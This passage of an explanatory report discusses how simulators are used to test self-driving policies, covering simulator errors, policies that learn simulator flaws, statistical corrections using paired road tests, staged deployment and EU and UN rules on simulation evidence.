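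Both checks can detect only false alarms, and only on or near the recorded path. The first was also partly bound to succeed, because the team had treated any violation by the human driver as a sign of an error in the map or the vehicle tracks, and had corrected it. Neither would reveal false passes, such as a plan that succeeds among replayed cars but fails among real ones. The researchers also limited the events to four seconds to keep the generated images from becoming distorted.

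The planners also never drove a real car in this study. Only the software that detects other road users was tested on one. One detector, trained on the nuScenes cars, scored 0.041 out of 1 for finding vehicles with the new car's five cameras, even with the correct calibration, and it still relied on the nuScenes cars' camera height and time between frames. Correcting for these differences, without retraining, raised its score to 0.420. In a second detector, the same timing assumption gave parked cars a speed of 0.41 metres per second.

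The team then tested PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, in 16-second simulations. It passed 89.7 per cent of events when given the true positions of other vehicles, and 71.4 per cent when given the uncorrected detector's output. Simulators that give the policy true positions, as Waymax and nuPlan do, would produce only the higher figure. The lower figure is also worrying because the detector scored just 0.029 on these events, so most of the test probably doesn't depend on detecting other vehicles well.

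### Policies that learn the simulator's flaws

A policy trained in a simulator can learn tricks that depend on the simulator's errors. Goff and colleagues found one in their image-warping simulator. When the simulated car is half a metre left of the recorded path, the simulator has to stretch the recorded image and fill in areas that the camera never saw. Both steps leave visible flaws, which grow as the car gets further from the recorded path. The correct action is to steer back to the right, so the policy can learn to steer right whenever it detects the flaws of a leftward shift, without learning where the lane is. Goff and colleagues report that their policy did use the flaws to predict its action, which they call cheating.

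Camera images from a real road don't have the flaws that warping creates in simulated ones. A policy that relied entirely on those flaws would get no signal when it drifted, and would keep drifting. A test in the same simulator would not reveal this, even with new streets or new weather, because the program warps those images in the same way. The earlier tests in MetaDrive were more informative because that simulator draws its images from scratch. The policy trained on warped images passed all of them, so by then it could evidently steer without the flaws.

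comma.ai's world model has a different fault. Goff and colleagues commanded the simulated car to move half a metre sideways over 25 steps, which is five seconds, and measured how far it appeared to move in the generated video. Averaged over 1,500 runs, the movement was in the right direction but smaller than commanded. If the model showed, say, 80 per cent of each sideways movement, a car that had drifted 50 centimetres would produce images of a 40-centimetre drift. The policy would then see its own mistakes as smaller than they were, and so would a test that judged the driving from the images. The measurement has limits of its own, because it came from another neural network, whose estimates of lane-line positions are off by about 16 centimetres on average even in real video.

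The general problem resembles the winner's curse. Write a policy's simulated score as

$$\hat J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is its value on the road and $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Training raises the sum. It may do so by improving the driving or by finding behaviour for which $e(\pi)$ is large, and a second test in the same simulator contains the same $e(\pi)$. A different simulator has different errors, which the training had no chance to exploit.

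Some benchmarks also deliberately give the policy target points along its intended route, which can act as shortcuts. KE:SAI reports that policies learn to steer towards these points even when one lies off the road. Its training recipe withholds the points until the policy can drive without them, then hides each one 91 per cent of the time. With three points, about 75 per cent of the training samples at that stage contain none.

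### One policy in several simulators

Accurate simulators would agree with each other. KE:SAI's November 2026 release makes their agreement easier to study because it runs one policy, with the same weights, on six benchmarks. Earlier fully open policies either ran on a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each. On all six, KE:SAI's policy matches the best published policies that, like it, were trained only to imitate human driving, with no tuning for the benchmark. This is good evidence that the benchmarks reward some common skill.

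Different simulators can rank the same driving policies differently. Their scores can't be compared directly, because each benchmark has its own metric from 0 to 100, and a 60 on one and a 40 on another may describe equally good driving. Testing whether simulators agree therefore requires comparing how they rank several policies. The turn tests in *LaWanle* allow this for four policies in three simulators built from real recordings. The rank correlation is 0.4 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, 0.2 between Odyssey and HUGSIM, and −0.8 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. The policy that came last in AlpaSim came first in HUGSIM. Four policies are too few for a precise correlation, but a developer choosing among them would have chosen differently depending on the simulator.

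The choice of scenes can matter as much as the choice of simulator. When Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the open-loop score, the share of events passed on their own streets fell from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent. When they repeated the training on NAVSIM's recordings and tested the results on 180 events from that dataset, the share rose from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent. That rise is about two events and may be due to chance. But a developer who had tested only on the NAVSIM events would not have known that this training could increase collisions elsewhere.

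If two simulators give different results for the same test, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even when their results match. For example, two simulators that replay recorded traffic will both show a cyclist who never reacts to the car being tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues raise this problem with methods that pool results from several simulators, and they recommend that developers document which parts their simulators share with others.

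### Who can check the results

Realistic simulation takes a lot of computing time. In Zhu and colleagues' study, one short run in the world model took 17 seconds on a graphics processor, most of it spent generating video. The 100 million runs needed to measure a one-in-a-million crash rate directly would occupy that processor for 54 years. A run that kept the recorded images and simulated only the car's motion took 0.9 seconds. But on events where the world model gave two policies different outcomes, the faster simulation favoured the same policy as the world model only about 70 per cent of the time. Developers with less money have to accept less reliable comparisons or run fewer tests.

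The expense of comparing the simulator with the road also recurs, because a new version of the policy, a new camera or a change to the simulator can make earlier comparisons out of date. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue against reusing all the old evidence and against collecting all of it again. They call for methods that identify which comparisons a change has affected, but these methods still need to be developed.

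Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 188 released no code, data or other materials, and only two released both code and data. These are mostly academic papers, whose authors have more reason to share than companies do. Waymo publishes examples from its world model but no measurements of the model's accuracy, and it doesn't open its simulator to outside researchers. Exceptions include NVIDIA's open-source AlpaSim and KE:SAI's release, which includes the training data, the code and a log of more than 50 experiments, some of them failures.

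Secrecy matters more when developers judge their own product. The company that wants to release a policy also chooses the scenes, the traffic model, the scoring rules and the pass mark. Even honest choices can favor the policy. A developer who believes that drivers usually brake for a merging car could reasonably choose the rule-based traffic in Waymax and report a collision rate about a quarter of what replayed traffic would give. An outsider who saw only the result could not tell how much of it came from that choice.

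Failures on the road are harder to keep private than failures in simulation, which nobody outside the developer sees. Police officers, construction workers and passengers saw Waymo's cars where they should not have been, and California's regulator could act on those incidents without access to Waymo's software.

Regulators have begun to set conditions for simulated evidence. Under guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, developers should compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any claim that goes beyond the conditions they compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, checks simulation models against physical tests in its virtual-testing protocol. As Lambertenghi and colleagues note, that protocol allows the simulated car to have perfect perception, so a good result doesn't show that the real car would detect the hazard. Under both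 schemes, someone outside the company still needs to see how the simulator was built and where it has been wrong.

### Why developers use simulators anyway

A fault that appears in simulation harms nobody. One version of SimWAM, trained by imitation and then on the open-loop score, was at fault in collisions in 12.2 per cent of its test events, or about 11 in each set of 90. Discovering this in simulation took only computing time, while discovering it on the road would have meant hitting people's cars.

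That version also had the highest open-loop score of the five in the table, so a developer without a simulator would have had good reason to choose it. The simulator clearly revealed a problem, even though it used replayed traffic and was limited to four seconds. The alternatives to simulation have worse gaps in the cases that matter. Estimators that use only logs can give any policy a perfect score when the logs contain no crashes, and a road test large enough to compare two versions would take hundreds of millions of miles. A simulator's errors can at least be investigated. An engineer can change the braking delay or the traffic model, run the scene again and see whether the result changes. A few paired tests on a real road can then measure part of the remaining error.

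Waymo's safety record is also indirect evidence in favour of simulation. The company relies on it heavily, and its cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. But the record also reflects road testing, remote staff and restrictions on where the cars may go, so nobody can say how much simulation contributed. The same system sent cars into lanes where people were working, and Waymo discovered the fault on the road, where it put those workers at risk.

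## How can a little road testing correct a simulator?

A developer can run the same scenes on the road and in a simulator, measure the difference between the results, and use it to correct a much larger simulated test. The corrected estimate can be as accurate as one from much more road driving. The method works best for things that can be measured on every drive, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and helps much less with crashes.

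### Subtracting the simulator's error

In an invented example, a developer wants to know how close a policy comes, on average, to the nearest vehicle when crossing a junction. A test car makes 100 crossings, and the average distance is 10.0 metres. The developer rebuilds those 100 crossings in a simulator, where the average is 10.8 metres, so the simulator overstates the distance by 0.8 metres. A further 10,000 simulated crossings average 11.5 metres. Subtracting 0.8 gives a corrected estimate of 10.7 metres.

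The corrected estimate is better than the road average of 10.0 metres because the road sample was small, and its 100 crossings happened to be tighter than usual. In the simulator, the average distance is 10.8 metres for those crossings and 11.5 for crossings in general. If distances vary between crossings with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the road average has a standard error of 0.5 metres. If the simulator's error has a standard deviation of only 1 metre, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.11 metres. Road driving alone would need 2,000 crossings to match that.

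This correction depends on how much the simulator's error varies, not on how large it is. A simulator that was always exactly 3 metres out would be ideal, because the developer could subtract the 3 metres. A simulator that was right on average but wrong by 5 metres in either direction on any given crossing would be nearly useless.

With a poor simulator, subtracting its whole output can add more noise than it removes. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, therefore scale the simulator's results by a factor $\beta$, a standard statistical technique called control variates. With $n$ paired tests, where $F_i$ is the road result and $G_i$ the simulated one, and $k$ extra simulated results $G'_j$, the estimate is

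$$\hat\mu_{\text{CV}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the simple subtraction in the junction example. The value that minimises the variance is $\beta = \frac{k}{k+n}\,\text{Cov}(F,G)/\text{Var}(G)$, and the variance is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{CV}}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F),$$

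where $\rho$ is the correlation between road and simulated results for the same scene. Because the formula squares $\rho$, the benefit falls quickly as the correlation weakens. The table uses the formula to show how many ordinary road tests 138 paired tests are worth.

| Correlation | With 781 extra simulated runs | With unlimited simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 870 | 13,800 |
| 0.9 | 443 | 726 |
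| 0.7 | 236 | 271 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 184 |
| 0 | 138 | 138 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation helps only as much as running a third more road tests. At 0.995, the number of simulated runs is the main constraint, so running more of them helps.

### Nearly six times the data

The figures of 138 and 781 come from a real test by Luo and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA. They had road recordings of a driving policy at 138 junction events and on 75 stretches of curving road. They rebuilt each event in an internal simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded images, and let the same policy drive there. They also added 781 simulated junction events and 423 on curves.

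| Measurement | Road tests only | Corrected estimate | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle, junctions | 10.56 | 9.59 | 82.9% |
| Nearest vehicle, curves | 10.77 | 11.94 | 69.5% |
| Distance from lane centre, junctions | 0.707 | 0.692 | 81.7% |
| Distance from lane centre, curves | 0.638 | 0.665 | 74.3% |

For the nearest vehicle at junctions, the correlation was 0.995. By the team's calculation from the measured variances, matching the corrected estimate's precision without simulation would have taken 807 road events, nearly six times as many. (The formula gives slightly more, 870.)

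The technique can also combine two simulations, one of which takes less computation than the other. On the nuPlan benchmark, Luo and colleagues used open-loop results to make estimates of closed-loop results more precise. For displacement error in scenes near a long vehicle, 350 closed-loop runs supplemented by open-loop runs gave an estimate as precise as 715 closed-loop runs alone. An open-loop score can therefore save computation even if it is a poor guide to driving by itself.

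The correlation of 0.995 is good evidence that the simulator can reproduce what happened, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the policy did something else and other drivers had to respond. The simulator rebuilt each scene from the same drive that supplied the road measurement, and the same policy drove both times. If the policy makes the same choices again, the simulated car stays close to its recorded path, and its distance from other vehicles can hardly change.

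### Why crashes are harder

Luo and colleagues estimated averages of quantities that every drive produces. They say that their approach may not capture safety-critical concerns and that developers must also measure rare, extreme outcomes.

If a policy hits something in one junction crossing out of 1,000, there is an 87 per cent chance that 138 road crossings will include no collisions. Every $F_i$ is then zero, so its covariance with the simulator's results is zero, and so is the calculated $\beta$. The estimated collision rate is therefore zero, with no apparent uncertainty. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 avoids that absurd result, but the estimate then comes almost entirely from the simulator, because the road tests include no collisions to check it against.

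Even when the road tests include failures, a simulator may predict individual failures badly. In the earlier example of 1,000 track tests, the simulator missed a third of the real failures, and two-thirds of the failures it reported were false. The correlation between the simulated and real results was only 0.45, so correcting that simulator would cut the road testing needed to estimate the failure rate by a fifth at most.

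For rare events, a correlation of 0.9 roughly means that the simulator reproduces 90 per cent of real crashes and that 90 per cent of its simulated crashes also happen on the road. Nobody has shown that a simulator can do this for injury crashes. If one could, each of the two versions in the earlier comparison would need about 79 million miles instead of 415 million. Driving 79 million miles would still take Waymo's entire fleet several months.

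### What survives a poor simulator

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. In one of its standard applications, people classify a small number of galaxy images, software classifies many more, and the human labels correct the software's average. Here road or laboratory tests take the place of the human labels, and simulated runs take the place of the software's:

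$$\hat\mu_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - G_i\right).$$

This is the control-variate estimate with $\beta = 1$. Badithela and colleagues call the second term the rectifier. On average, the simulator's results cancel, leaving the average real result, however bad the simulator is. Even a simulator that produced random numbers would give an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one than the real tests alone.

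The team also wanted confidence intervals that hold with only a few dozen real tests. The usual control-variate interval depends on a variance estimated from those same tests, and if that estimate is too small, the interval will miss the true value more often than it should. Badithela and colleagues instead use a method that requires only a known minimum and maximum for the score. In a trial where a second simulator stood in for the real world, they found that the control-variate intervals could become less reliable as they added simulated runs.

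The method was tested on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired tests at a time. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25 per cent. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction just over 20 per cent. The width of the interval for the first policy's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. An interval of that width is useful for evaluating a robot that often drops things, but it is far too wide for evaluating a car that must almost never crash.

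The second policy's results also show that a correlation depends heavily on which tests are chosen. Objects could start in any of four positions, one of which was difficult in both reality and simulation. When the team left that position out, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, and simulation saved no real trials. The simulated results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict which of the easier trials would go badly. A driving simulator might likewise correlate well with road results across a mixture of empty motorways and busy junctions, yet poorly predict which junction crossings are dangerous.

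Sometimes a developer can improve a weak correlation by training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the scene. Luo and colleagues tried this on a four-legged robot and raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. But the training used 50 of the 200 paired tests, so the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6 per cent.

The corrected estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the paired scenes are a random sample of the driving that the developer wants to know about, and the extra simulated scenes represent the same driving. Road testing can easily break this condition. Suppose the simulator overstates distances by 0.5 metres on dry roads and 3 metres on wet ones, and a fifth of driving is in the wet. Its average error is then 1 metre. A developer who ran all the paired tests on dry days would subtract only 0.5 metres, and running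 more dry-day tests would make the estimate look more certain without correcting the remaining 0.5-metre error.

### A new policy or a new city

Paired tests measure the simulator's error only for the policy that drove in them. In the lorry example, suppose version A always stays behind the lorry and version B pulls out. Version A's tests may show almost no error, because nobody has to brake for a car that stays in its lane. They don't measure how far the simulated driver in the overtaking lane differs from a real one. Version A's correction would leave that error in place for version B, which therefore needs new paired tests that include the manoeuvre. A new city also needs new tests if its drivers or roads differ from those in the earlier ones.

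In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) use older results to train a neural network that predicts a test's outcome from a description of the scene. The training data can come from earlier policies, other places or a simulator. The network's average prediction over many scenes from the new setting replaces the simulator's average, and a few real tests in that setting correct it. The old data and the new tests do not have to be paired.

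The correction must use tests that the network was not trained on, because it could have memorised its training tests, which would make its error look smaller than it is. To use every new test for both training and measurement, the team splits the tests into groups and trains a separate network for each group, leaving that group out. It then measures each network's error on the group left out.

In one experiment, researchers evaluated how a policy trained on American recordings performed in Germany. They had American test results, about 87,000 German scenes without results, and a limited number of German tests. Their method cut the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20 per cent, so 100 German tests gave an estimate as precise as about 118 to 125 would have given without it. In another experiment, they evaluated the latest of six versions of a policy, using 200 tests of that version and 1,000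 of each earlier one. The variance fell by 38.4 per cent, making the estimate as precise as one from about 325 tests of the latest version alone.

Neither experiment measured how a car performed on the road. The German study estimated displacement error, and the study of successive versions used results from the AlpaSim simulator in place of road results. Luo and colleagues stress that the scenes and tests in the final estimate must come from the setting where the policy will operate, so old data can reduce the number of new tests but cannot eliminate the need for them.

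### Using a simulator to reweight logs

A developer with no road tests of the new policy can still combine a simulator with logs from another driver. In 2023, Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, split the importance weight for each state and action into two factors:

$$\frac{d^{\pi}_{\text{road}}}{d^{\pi_b}_{\text{road}}} = \frac{d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}{d^{\pi_b}_{\text{road}}} \times \frac{d^{\pi}_{\text{road}}}{d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}.$$

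Suppose the logged drivers spend 1 per cent of their time in the overtaking lane beside a lorry, and the candidate spends 10 per cent of its time there in simulation and would spend 8 per cent on the road. The two factors are 10, from logged to simulated driving, and 0.8, from simulated to road driving. The first is large but fairly easy to learn, because the developer has samples of both kinds of driving. The second is harder to learn because the candidate has never driven on the road, but it stays close to 1 if the simulator is good. The method learns the second factor from the logged transitions and uses it to reweight the simulated results.

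Katdare and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm and several small simulated control tasks, but not on cars. For the arm, the simulator alone had about a third of the mean squared error of the best method that used only logs, and the combined method cut the simulator's error by 62 per cent. The method still needs coverage, because the bound on its error grows with the largest value of the first factor. If the logged drivers never pull out, that factor is infinite, and only new driving, such as probe drives chosen to fill gaps in the logs, can supply the missing evidence.

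### From silent running to driverless service

Developers can collect road evidence in stages, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new policy receives live sensor data and plans a path, but a human or an older version of the software controls the car. This shows how the policy handles dirty lenses, low sun and objects that nobody thought to simulate, and whether the car's computer can run it fast enough. It also produces the kind of scenes from a new city that *X4Val* needs.

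Silent running is open-loop evaluation in live traffic, so it cannot show how other people would respond to the policy. It can still help in choosing later tests. If the policy would pull out from behind lorries ten times as often as people do, the paired tests should include plenty of overtaking.

In supervised driving, the policy controls the car while a trained person stays ready to take over. The developer can observe how real drivers react, how quickly the brakes respond, and whether the car recovers from its own small errors. The developer can also rebuild each drive in the simulator and use the two drives as a paired test.

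Takeovers complicate those comparisons because they hide what the policy would have done next. Suppose the supervisor takes over in 20 of 1,000 scenes, preventing ten collisions, and no collisions occur in the other scenes. The policy's true collision rate is 1 per cent, but leaving out the 20 scenes gives a rate of zero, and counting every takeover as a collision gives 2 per cent. The developer can simulate what would have happened after each takeover, but that means relying on the simulator in the same scenes where the road test was supposed to check it.

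A limited driverless service shows whether the car can deal with police directions, closed lanes or a confused passenger when there is no supervisor in the driver's seat to step in, and whether remote staff can handle several stranded cars at once. Waymo's faults in floods and construction zones appeared during this kind of service. The developer can limit the harm by restricting how many cars run, on which roads and in what weather, but the results then apply only to those conditions.

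At every stage where the policy drives, the developer can compare how often common events happen with the simulator's forecast, even before there are enough crashes to estimate a crash rate. Suppose the simulator predicts two episodes of hard braking per 1,000 miles, but the cars have 40 in their first 10,000 miles rather than 20. If the episodes are independent, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The developer then has good reason to stop adding cars and find out what the simulator got wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. If the numbers matched, that would support the simulator's forecast of hard braking, but it would not prove that its crash rate was right.

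### What regulators require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a manufacturer that wants European Union approval for a fully automated vehicle to show that its simulations are credible. The regulation is in force and was last consolidated on 24 March 2026. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

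The manufacturer has to set out the evidence in a "simulation handbook". Among other things, it must:

- keep every version of the simulator used for certification and trace each result to the version that produced it;
- state the simulator's assumptions and limits, and justify the tolerated difference between simulated and real results;
- compare the simulator with real measurements, such as speed, time to collision or the moment when braking starts;
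- find the settings that most affect the results, estimate how uncertain they are, and calculate how that uncertainty affects the output.

If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer must add a suitable safety margin. The approval authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of its own. Approval then defines the uses for which the simulator's results count as evidence.

The regulation sets no minimum correlation or maximum error. The manufacturer proposes the threshold and shows that the simulator meets it. This flexibility is reasonable, because a brake model and a model of pedestrians need different tests, but it leaves much to the authority's judgement. The regulation also doesn't make the manufacturer correct simulated results with paired tests, although these would supply much of the evidence it requires. Manufacturers may reuse results from earlier assessments, which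 is sensible for a brake model on an unchanged car but risky for simulated traffic when a new driving policy behaves differently from the old one.

Simulation is only part of the approval process. The regulation's test scenarios include lane changes with vehicles approaching from behind, roadworks marked by cones, and officers directing traffic. These cover the lorry scene and the kinds of situation that led to Waymo's November recalls. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and show in a yearly report that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before sale.

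The EU also limits the scale of deployment. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the existing scheme for driverless vehicles allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. This amendment starts to lift the limit for automated valet parking and leaves the simulation requirements unchanged. If 1,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 75 million miles and, at Waymo's current rate, be in about 50 injury crashes. That is enough to roughly estimate the injury crash rate, but far too little driving to measure the death rate.

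The United Nations rules are newer and not yet in force. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it draft Regulation No. 185. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. Countries that object will not be bound by it.

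A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, covers countries such as the United States that belong to a different agreement. Each country decides how much of the regulation to put into national law, and can decline if it explains why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

A draft global regulation would require manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of their simulations, track tests and road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and report serious events after deployment. The co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these measures and on the company's safety management than on strict pass-or-fail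 tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and identify its limitations.

UN negotiators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists unresolved issues, including how credible a simulation must be, how to treat its uncertainty and how large a safety margin to require.
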